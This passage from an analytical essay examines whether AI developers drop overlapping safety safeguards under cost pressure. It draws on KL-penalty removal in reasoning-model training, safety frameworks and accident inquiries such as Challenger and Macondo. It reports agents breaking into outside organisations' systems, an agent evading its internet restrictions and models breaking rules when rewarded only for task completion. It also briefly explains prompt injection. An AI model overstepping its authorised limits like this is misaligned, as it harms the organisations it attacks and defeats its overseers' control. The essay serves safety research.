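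OpenAI weakened this safeguard through an addition, not a removal, and its account doesn't mention saving money. The case doesn't support the claim that such a loss stays hidden for long, because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations and OpenAI recognised it within days. A fault that appeared only in rare requests could have lasted much longer.

### The KL penalty and why some teams removed it

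The KL penalty is a better example of removal. In RLHF, it discourages a model from drifting to where it could exploit the reward model's errors. Engineers calculate it by keeping a frozen copy of the starting model and comparing the two models' probabilities for each token of an answer.

In 2025 several teams training reasoning models left out the penalty for moving far from the starting model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) justified this briefly in *DAPO*, an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They wrote that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, but a model that learns long chains of thought can move a long way from its starting point, so the restriction isn't necessary. Their reward also came from checking the final answer to a mathematics problem, so there was no reward model to exploit.

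The French developer Mistral gave a similar argument in *Magistral* (2025), its report on its first reasoning model, and added a second reason. Mistral found that the model drifted substantially anyway, and considered the computing cost of keeping the frozen copy "unjustified". This is direct evidence of cost pressure, because Mistral itself gives cost as a reason for the removal.

*UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing the KL penalty, although some recipes of the same period kept it, including REINFORCE++ and one from the Chinese developer Kimi. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of this work, mistakenly includes a KL penalty in DAPO's formula. If specialists can overlook a removal like this after it is published, outsiders have little chance of noticing one when the recipe is unpublished.

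ByteDance and Mistral kept clipping, another limit on drift, which restrains how far a training update moves the model from the version just before it. They raised clipping's upper limit so that the model could explore more. Only the KL penalty compared the model with the original, because clipping's baseline is updated during training.

### What the tests of the removal measured

Yu and colleagues tested their recipe on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. They added five techniques one after another, and the score rose from 30 to 50. Removing the KL penalty was not one of the five, so the results don't show how its removal affected even mathematics performance. Mistral's ablations covered batch size and the choice of training problems, among other things, but not the KL penalty or safety. Mistral did check that the trained model could still follow instructions and use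 tools, and its scores on both were slightly higher than before.

*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) describes an experiment that removed the penalty itself. Performance changed little, but the reported results cover only the accuracy and length of answers to mathematics problems.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, came closer to measuring the effect on safety. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured how much worse the models became at others, including two sets of safety tests. Reinforcement learning gave similar results with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. But they averaged the safety results with those for mathematics and other tasks, so stable scores elsewhere could hide a loss of safety.

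They attribute the models' stability to the source of the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just written itself, known as on-policy data. When Chen and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model general knowledge from another model's answers, its accuracy on other tasks fell by an average of 38.5 points. There was no loss when it learned from its own answers through reinforcement learning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) likewise argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the starting model.

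If they are right, on-policy data and the KL penalty each partly make up for the absence of the other, so removing only the penalty in a test will change little. Dropping the penalty could then be sensible as long as training stays on-policy. But engineers have a reason to relax that condition, because waiting for fresh answers leaves expensive processors idle. Mistral lets its system keep writing an answer while the model's weights are being updated, so parts of the answer come from older versions. Chen and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because refreshing the answers only once per pass through the training data was often enough to prevent most of the loss.

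Shenfeld and colleagues' results also support the penalty's original purpose. They found that a model forgets more the further it moves from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports that this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across the Shenfeld experiments. Chen and colleagues found that the connection did not always hold in their own experiments.

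### Does training on checkable answers preserve safety?

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code with checkable answers. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. In models that had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning, it rose by about 25 points.

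This looks like good news for anyone who wants to drop the penalty, but Cho and colleagues kept it in their own training runs, and none of their ablations removed it. Their theory also assumes that it is there. They show that the ideal result of training with a penalty of strength β is

p*(r) ∝ p₀(r) · exp(g(r)/β)

where r is a way of tackling the task, p₀(r) is how often the starting model used it, and g(r) is how often it succeeds. Training therefore shifts the model towards successful approaches, and a smaller β makes the shift stronger.

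Suppose the starting model works within the rules 95% of the time and takes a forbidden shortcut 5% of the time. If both approaches succeed equally often, the shortcut's share stays at 5% for any β above zero. Cho and colleagues call this condition "independence" and assume it in their proof that safety does not change. Now suppose the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and the permitted approach only 60%. If training reaches its optimum, the shortcut's share is about 7% when β is 1, 51% when β is 0.1, and almost 100% when β is 0.01.

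Cho and colleagues used penalty strengths of only 0.0001 and 0.001. With a penalty that weak, even a slight advantage for harmful behaviour would eventually outweigh it, so the penalty probably wasn't what kept their models safe. More likely, the models stayed safe because training stopped early and harmful text seldom helps solve mathematics problems.

The average also hides differences between models. The next table shows the share of harmful answers on the largest of the five test sets, which has 1,000 prompts.

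| Starting model | Reinforcement learning on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (GRPO method) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (REINFORCE++ method) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

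The large falls in harmful answers came from a specialised mathematics model that was very unsafe before training. The other four models all gave harmful answers slightly or moderately more often after training. Three of those increases are small enough to be chance, but the largest model's rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is less likely to be. On the four smaller test sets, that model's results changed by no more than 2.5 points.

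Independence is also less likely to hold for agents, since breaking a rule can be the easiest way to finish a task. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), the starting model completed tasks safely under restricted permissions in 72.9% of attempts. After training that rewarded only task completion, the figure was 25.0%. When the reward also penalised violations, it was 91.7%, and the model did more useful work than before training. The experiment shows that training on a checkable reward can make a model less safe when unsafe behaviour increases the reward. It did not test the KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether a stronger one would have prevented the fall.

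### The case for keeping the penalty

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the penalty. When a model trains on an imperfect reward, it ends up further from the ideal as the reward's errors grow and as the penalty shrinks. This supports keeping the penalty wherever a learned model supplies the reward, but it applies less to training on mathematics problems with known answers.

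There is also evidence for narrowing the penalty that keeps a fine-tuned model close to the original. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applied the penalty only to tokens related to safety, such as those that begin a refusal. Attacks succeeded less often than when the penalty covered all tokens. Too strong a penalty stopped the model from learning its new task. A developer that found the ordinary penalty too restrictive could therefore weaken it for most tokens and keep it for those related to safety.

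But the penalty preserves the starting model's behavior, good or bad. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), training rewarded safety, and the weakest penalty produced the safest model, which resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning. With a stronger penalty, the model resisted 98.3% and kept its abilities. Yu and colleagues started from a base model that had not been through safety training, so a penalty would have had little safety to preserve. Mistral started Magistral Medium from a model already trained to follow instructions, so a penalty would have had more to preserve.

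*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) has since described a safety training recipe that also switches off the KL penalty and uses another AI model to judge whether answers are safe. That judge can make mistakes that training may exploit, so the safety part of the reward lacks the exact checking that Yu and colleagues relied on.

To isolate the penalty's effect on safety, researchers could train a safety-trained model with and without it and report safety results for each version. No one appears to have published such a test for the recipes that dropped the penalty. The public evidence therefore shows that developers removed a component that may have helped with safety, in one case partly to save computing, and judged their recipes mainly by capability, but it doesn't show that their models became less safe as a result.

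### Less time for testing

A company can also keep a safety step but give it less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests by staff and outside groups from months to days. People familiar with the process told the newspaper the tests had become less thorough as the company hurried to release new models. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

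Both accounts could be true. A company that automates its tests can run more of them in less time, but a shorter period gives people fewer chances to find a problem that nobody thought to write a test for. The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o, two weeks after the newspaper's report, came from open-ended use of the model. The claim that competition shortened the testing comes from unnamed people who spoke to the newspaper, and the report doesn't show that shorter testing caused a particular failure to be missed.

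### Permission to match a weaker competitor

Several companies have written policies that allow them to lower their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a Centre for the Governance of AI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compare a model's risk with that of other developers' models. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

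Anthropic has broadened the circumstances in which it may loosen its safeguards. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government authorities. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI must confirm the competitor's position, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

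Both companies argue that when a dangerous model is already available, a strict safeguard on their own model prevents little additional harm. This is close to the reasoning behind a single-removal test, because the companies consider what would change if one company weakened its protection while everyone else stayed the same. Williams and colleagues warn that many such decisions could each add a small risk and together add a large one. They also doubt that a company can accurately judge a competitor's safeguards from outside. They point out that for accidents such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so a second such model adds to the harm.

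They compare the argument to the case of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness that all of them helped to cause.

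None of the frameworks gives cost as the reason for these clauses. Williams and colleagues infer that cost may play a part, since safeguards are expensive and slow to build. They also point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, which gives companies a reason to keep safeguards. The clauses are only permissions, and the brief does not describe a company using one.

### Weaker promises to pause

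In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. Under the revised policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Semafor's headline that month described the change as a way to avoid slowing development. The wording suggests a concern with competition more than with the expense of any safeguard, because the obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. One argument for such a condition is that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

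Weaker limits don't always give a developer a competitive advantage. In the same period, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of the models. Axios reported that Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

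Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, using mainly public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Several are known for their concern about advanced AI, so readers may reasonably discount the grades. Changes to written commitments are easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. But a weaker promise doesn't prove that a company has removed any safeguard from a model.

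### When companies stopped and added safeguards

The strongest evidence against a steady loss of safeguards comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* explains that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI had added the costly monitoring described earlier.

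Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised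 limits in internal tests.

These decisions delayed valuable products in a highly competitive market, so they are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers always give in to cost pressure. They also show that a company can be stricter in practice than in its written promises. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after narrowing its commitment to do so.

But most of these pauses followed incidents the companies could see. The hypothesis concerns safeguards whose removal has no visible effect, and a company that reacts quickly to a break-in may still drop a data filter if removing it doesn't change test results. The shelved release is stronger counter-evidence, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public had used the model. The second pause came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the safeguards it had added by then did not prevent another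 escape from its restrictions.

### What an outsider can observe

Nobody has publicly documented a major developer losing all its overlapping safeguards one by one. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because developers keep most of their training recipes secret. Yu and colleagues published theirs partly because leading developers had concealed key details of how they trained reasoning models. Mistral removed the KL penalty, and outsiders know this only because Mistral disclosed it.

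The lack of any documented case is only weak evidence that no major developer has gone through the full sequence. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that at least one has, and a 10% chance that the public would have learned of it if so. The lack of a documented case should then lower the first estimate only to about 18%. Developers' secrecy isn't evidence that the sequence has happened, either, since they have commercial reasons to hide good recipes as well as bad ones.

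Some losses are also more likely than others to become public. Break-ins and flattering chatbots attract attention, and journalists can compare two versions of a written policy. But when a company leaves a data filter out of its next training run, there is no announcement and, if the other safeguards are working, no incident. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often lost protections are discovered quickly.

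## What accident investigations show about safeguards lost in sequence

AI developers keep most of their records private, but a major accident can force an organisation to open its files. Investigators can then read internal memos, see who approved each change and question the people involved. Their reports describe how whole organisations lost safeguards over months or years, and no public source yet does the same for an AI company.

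### Rasmussen's model of drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on court reports of several disasters, including those at the Bhopal chemical plant, the Chernobyl reactor and the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, where a ferry capsized. He argued that they did not happen because several unrelated failures coincided. The organisations had moved gradually towards an accident under pressure to be cost-effective in a competitive market. (Chernobyl fits this awkwardly, since a Soviet state power station had no competitors.)

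In his model, people can do a job in many ways within three limits. If the work costs too much, the company fails. If it takes too much effort, the staff can't keep it up, and if it becomes too careless, someone gets hurt. Managers push work away from the first limit by demanding efficiency, and workers move it away from the second by finding easier methods. Both pressures tend to move work towards the third limit.

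People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Most of these variations do no harm, but the two steady pressures favour the cheaper and easier ones, so in the model work can become unsafe without anyone deciding to be unsafe. Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but only while someone keeps them going.

### Why redundant defences decay

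Rasmussen argues that in a system with defence in depth, breaching one of the redundant defences has no immediate, visible effect, so people may not notice that they have done it. He concludes that where cost pressure dominates, the defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time". His argument long predates large language models, but it is very close to the hypothesis about AI safety steps.

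He adds that how far one person can safely go depends on which defences other people have already breached. His example is the Zeebrugge ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left harbour with its bow doors open. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Other managers had moved it to a route with an unsuitable berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to run its part of the business cheaply, and none could see the state of all the defences.

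The same problem would arise in a company with separate teams for training data, refusal training and classifiers. In the earlier example, dropping a safeguard adds 0.9 percentage points of harm if the other two are in place, but 90 points if both are gone. An engineer who doesn't know what the other teams have dropped can't tell which figure applies.

Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, also explains why the time a breach stays hidden matters. If each of three independent barriers breaks down once a year and staff take about four days to notice and repair it, each barrier is out of action about 1% of the time, and all three are out together 0.0001% of the time. If breakdowns are just as frequent but staff take 37 days, each barrier is out about 10% of the time and all three are out together 0.1% of the time, a thousand times as much. Rasmussen therefore expects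 more benefit from finding hidden faults sooner than from making them rarer.

He also expects companies to cut separate safety programmes first when money is short, because a successful programme has no visible results. But his model describes a tendency, and he doesn't measure how often defences decay this way or how long it takes.

### Challenger and the seal that stopped being a backup

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was a backup for the first. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, came to depend on the first ring alone.

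A pressure test in 1977 showed that the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center warned that the gap could make the seals leak, and one called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". NASA still classified the joint in 1980 as Criticality 1R, where the R stood for redundant. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed above about 40% of maximum pressure.

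After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup. On 17 December they changed the classification to Criticality 1, which the Rogers Commission describes as a failure point without a backup. NASA's rules required such a system to survive a single failure, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983 and the shuttle kept flying.

Many people went on treating the joint as redundant. Documents that tracked O-ring damage still used the old label long after the change, and a senior review in February 1985 accepted the damage partly because of "redundancy". Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle programme, testified that he had approved the waiver expecting the first ring always to be there. When flights began to damage the first ring, Thiokol justified the damage partly by assuming that the second would work, even though the waiver had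 accepted weakness in the second ring.

The Marshall managers had correctly recorded the loss of the backup, but later decisions were still made as if it were there. Relying on old test results after another safeguard has been lost is a similar mistake.

The flight record shows how the accepted level of damage rose:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
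| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of first rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches, and accepted this because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test |
| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed a first ring on the coldest launch so far, and heat had reached a second ring | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
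| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, a first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches without ever sealing, and the second had eroded by 0.032 inches | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

The original design allowed for no erosion, but NASA came to judge new damage against past damage, so the baseline moved. By 1984 the margin between the worst expected damage and the damage known to be survivable was about 5%, and in 1985 the actual damage was nearly twice the predicted maximum. A commission member suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, that NASA had loosened its criteria for flying as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed that it had in the case where the first ring never sealed.

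One of the safety checks made damage more likely. Before each flight, engineers forced air into the joints to test the rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from heat. When they raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%, and at 200 pounds it was 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

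An important difference between *Challenger* and the hypothesis is that the loss was visible, since engineers recovered the boosters and measured the damage. People can evidently lose a safeguard even when they see the damage, if they find a reason to accept each new sign of trouble. The second ring also stopped being a dependable backup because of a design fault, not because anyone removed it to save money.

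### How Vaughan explains the same decisions

The familiar explanation of the *Challenger* disaster is that managers cut corners to stay on schedule. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls the general theory behind such explanations the "amoral calculator" model, in which a company breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it would lose by being caught.

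Vaughan recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that her study became a revisionist account after mistakes in her own early reasoning led her to mistakes in the documentary record. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her conclusion that engineers and managers "together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on as if nothing was wrong. In her account, they were mostly following their own procedures. When a ring came back damaged, they investigated, calculated a safe limit and presented their reasons at a formal review, and the reviewers accepted them.

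Each acceptance then became a precedent for the next. Mulloy testified that a launch constraint required his team to show that the latest damage was "within our experience base". Every flight that landed safely with damage added to that experience, so the procedure made more damage acceptable. Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, in which people move further from the original standard in small steps, each close to the one before.

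The commission's evidence suggests that not every step followed the rules, although Psych Safety, a guide to research on workplace safety, summarises Vaughan as finding that nobody broke any. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. In December 1985, while work on a solution to the O-ring problem was still going on, a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote to his company's project director asking to have the problem closed, and the director then asked NASA to close it. When the commission asked Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry five days before the launch marked the problem as closed, and Marshall's managers later called that entry an error.

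Vaughan's main argument could still hold if some people broke the rules. If most of the dangerous decisions went through approved channels, punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented them. An AI company could likewise drop each safety step with a test result, a meeting and a signature to justify it.

### Bhopal and protections lost for separate reasons

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal and killed thousands of people. Accounts of the disaster generally agree that three of the plant's protections were out of action, each for its own reason:

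- A refrigeration unit should have kept the chemical cold enough to slow any reaction. Managers had shut it down months earlier, reportedly to save money.
- A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas. It was on standby, because the plant had stopped producing the chemical some weeks before, although tons of it remained in storage.
- A flare tower should have burned off gas that got past the scrubber. It had no connection to the tank, because workers had taken out a corroded length of pipe and not yet replaced it.

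Only the loss of the refrigeration unit can be explained simply as cost-cutting. Industrial equipment is often on standby or under repair, so a manager who asked about any one protection could have heard a plausible answer. The plant was so dangerous because several protections were unavailable at the same time. Even in working order, the scrubber and flare were probably too small for a release of that size, so the plant's design may have provided less redundancy than its managers believed.

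*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) examines latent failures, which are earlier decisions whose damage can stay hidden for years until a mistake or unusual event exposes it. Reason lists understaffing, inadequate procedures, poor training, badly planned maintenance and defective equipment, and considers that all of them played a significant part in the Bhopal, *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters.

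### Macondo and the decisions that saved time

The Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on 20 April 2010, destroying the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig and killing eleven workers. The crew was temporarily closing the well for the oil company BP. Heavy drilling mud had been helping to hold back the oil and gas, and BP planned to replace much of it with lighter seawater before setting a second cement plug higher in the well.

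According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the most troubling part of the procedure was that the crew removed the mud while the cement at the bottom was the only physical barrier to oil and gas rising through the central pipe. Safety then depended heavily on a pressure test, which the crew misread, and on their noticing any flow from the well in time.

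The commission's report includes a table of nine decisions that increased the risk. BP did not wait for more of the devices that keep the pipe centred while cement sets around it. It also skipped a survey of the finished cement and installed no extra barriers. Halliburton, the cement contractor, did not wait for the results of a cement stability test. All nine decisions had a less risky alternative. Seven saved time, and the commission marked the effect of the other two on time as unclear.

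Seven out of nine is not strong evidence of cost pressure, because the commission chose these decisions partly because they might have saved time. The table's title calls them examples of decisions that increased risk "while potentially saving time". The table doesn't show what share of all risky decisions did so, or how often the same companies spent extra time on safety.

The commission also said that it could not tell whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option to save money. It did not object to cheaper methods that were proven to be equally safe, but it criticized BP's team for apparently having no formal system for checking whether they were. None of the nine decisions seems to have gone through a full risk analysis.

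BP reviewed the original design of the well carefully, but it did not normally give the same scrutiny to changes in drilling procedures in the final weeks. The plan for closing the well changed repeatedly in the last eight days. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it reviewed its training recipe carefully at the start, then accepted late changes one at a time with less scrutiny.

### Disputed causes

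People still disagree about how far money drove the decisions at Macondo. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) reported that commission members did not believe individual BP workers had consciously put profit before safety, and questioned how the members had reached that view. A harsher staff document listed eleven unnecessary decisions, but it was withdrawn from the chief counsel's presentation at the last minute, according to SEJ's *Chart Pulled from Spill Commission Counsel's Report Belies Conclusions*. The judge in the later civil trial found "gross negligence", according to a chapter on the blowout from Brookings (2016).

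Union Carbide, the American parent company of the Bhopal plant, has long maintained that a worker deliberately let water into the storage tank. Sabotage would explain what started the reaction, but not why the protections that should have limited the release were not working. Rasmussen argues more generally that if a system's defences have already worn away, preventing one trigger will probably only delay the accident until another sets it off.

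The disputes matter for the third link in the hypothesis, that cost favours removing safeguards. The physical loss of protection is well established at Macondo and in the *Challenger* joint, but the motives are much less certain. In both cases, the savings could have influenced people who sincerely believed they were acting safely. That explanation would fit Rasmussen's and Vaughan's models better than deliberate gambling would.

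### What accidents alone can't show

Accident investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, so they don't see the organisations that did the same things and had no accident. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 companies have a serious accident, and that 9 of those 10 had been cutting safeguards. If 90% of the other 990 companies had also been cutting them, the accident rate is 1% both for companies that cut safeguards and for those that didn't. If only 30% of the others had, the rates are about 2.9% and 0.14%, a twentyfold difference. Reports on the ten accidents would be the same in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether cutting safeguards made an accident more likely.

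The investigators' own evidence includes some of the missing comparisons. The Titan rocket, on which Thiokol based its shuttle booster, had a single O-ring in each joint. More than a thousand of these joints had flown without a failure, so the lack of a backup ring was not enough to cause a disaster. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly and usually kept hot gas away from the ring, whereas the shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them. NASA had used the Titan's record to justify flying the shuttle with one dependable ring despite this difference.

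Macondo has a comparison of its own. Four months earlier, a crew on another rig owned by Transocean, which also owned the *Deepwater Horizon*, had been replacing mud with seawater in a North Sea well. Only one barrier held back the oil and gas, and it had passed its pressure test. It failed, but the crew shut the well in time. The incident cost the company about 11 days and more than £5 million, and the warnings that followed never reached the *Deepwater Horizon* crew. Depending on one tested barrier can evidently end in a delay or in a catastrophe. (Laboratory experiments have examined what people learn from narrow escapes of this kind.)

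The selection problem also affected the *Challenger* engineers. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that they had advised against launching below 53°F. The O-rings were at 31°F on *Challenger*'s last flight. The night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but only three cases in the twenty flights at 66°F or above.

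### Hindsight and how to guard against it

Knowing the outcome also affects how people read the evidence. Rasmussen points out that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can disrupt an office by "working-according-to-rules". An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident. He adds that the cause an investigator names depends on whether the search stops at the crew, their managers or the regulator.

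People wrote down the danger to *Challenger* before the accident, so investigators did not identify it only in hindsight. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that the joint could fail and cause "loss of human life". But many projects that never fail also have warnings in their files, and nobody publishes those. A fair test of whether warnings predict accidents would have to count them too.

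Reason compares latent failures to disease-causing organisms already present in the body, but admits that the comparison would be worthless if investigators could find such failures only after an accident. Researchers would need to define warning signs in advance and show that the signs predict accidents in many kinds of systems.

He also cites figures from less dramatic events. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Operators initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the rest originated in maintenance or management. This suggests that organisational causes aren't limited to famous disasters, although the figures cover only events that went wrong.

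A fair comparison group would consist of organisations with similar technology, hazards and cost pressure. Before knowing the outcomes, researchers would record which safeguards each organisation had lost and in what order, then follow all the organisations for years. The order matters because the hypothesis concerns protections that disappear one after another while the remaining ones hide the effect of each loss.

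The two American commissions had no comparison group, because each had to explain a single accident. Reason cites a comparison of safe and unsafe companies, matched on other characteristics, that Kjellén published in 1983. The companies differed most in how much their senior managers cared about safety, and next most in whether they had an effective system for collecting safety information. This is the right kind of design, and the result supports the idea that companies do better when they can see the state of their defences. But it doesn't test whether losing redundant safeguards in sequence leads to accidents.

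The accident record therefore shows that large, technically expert organisations can lose safeguards in sequence. It can't be used to estimate how likely any organisation, including an AI developer, is to have an accident after trimming its safeguards.

### Applying the idea to AI

Writers on computer security were using Vaughan's idea before the current generation of AI. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) links it to computer security using the example of a 2014 plane crash in which the pilots had ignored procedures, checklists and warning signs.

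Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay, mainly to agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending messages or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. This technique is known as prompt injection. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let agents act on such untrusted material as if the model were reliable. Nothing usually goes wrong, so companies gradually become less careful or stop asking a person to approve the agent's actions.

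He concludes that companies are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) endorsed the argument in a post with the same title as the essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm and made headlines.

The parallel with the O-rings is close, since in both cases people treat past success as proof of a safety margin that nobody has measured. But Rehberger describes only one safeguard, human approval, weakening because it seldom seems necessary. He doesn't show several redundant safeguards disappearing in turn, and he argues by analogy rather than studying how often companies drop human approval. Some cases may also involve no drift. NASA's written standard did not allow O-ring erosion, whereas a company that gives an agent broad permissions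 from the first day may have had no stricter standard to abandon.

### Where AI training differs from an industrial plant

Engineers usually know what a physical barrier is for. A plant manager who disconnects a flare, which burns gas, knows which protection is gone. In model training, a step may protect against a failure that nobody has linked to it. For example, a team can remove the KL penalty for sound technical reasons without thinking of it as a safety decision. Rasmussen recommends making the limits of safe operation visible to the people doing the work, which is much harder when nobody knows what a step prevents.

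This is a difference of degree, because the purpose of a safeguard can become unclear in engineering too. A committee that reviewed the shuttle in 1980 reported its understanding that the second O-ring was mainly there to test the first, and that redundancy was "not a requirement". NASA's booster manager later told the Rogers Commission that this idea was "totally foreign" to him. If NASA's reviewers and managers could disagree about the purpose of a physical part, an AI company could easily lose track of why it added a set of documents to its training data.

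AI developers can test a model with a safeguard switched off, usually without putting anyone at risk, whereas NASA could not launch a crew with an O-ring removed. Some AI safeguards also leave evidence like the eroded rings. When a classifier blocks a harmful answer that the model should have refused, the company's logs can show that the first layer failed and the second held. A filter on training data leaves no such evidence, because it works by keeping the model from learning certain things.

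Unlike the shuttle, AI systems face attackers who look for weaknesses and can share what they find. The shuttle's O-rings were vulnerable to cold, but that didn't make cold mornings more likely. A long run without harm is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than it was for the shuttle, since a single person who discovers that a safeguard is gone can exploit the gap repeatedly.

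## What experiments show about how people judge narrow escapes and gradual change

Accident investigators can show that an organisation took more risk after a run of good outcomes, but not that the good outcomes were the reason. For example, NASA's managers accepted more O-ring damage as safe flights accumulated, but they also had a launch schedule to keep. An experimenter can separate these influences by giving two groups the same facts about a hazard and telling only one group about an earlier narrow escape. If the group that was told reliably takes more risk, the news of the escape is the cause.

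But taking more risk after a success is sometimes reasonable. Whether people overreact to a clean record depends on how much evidence of safety it provides.

### How much a run without harm proves

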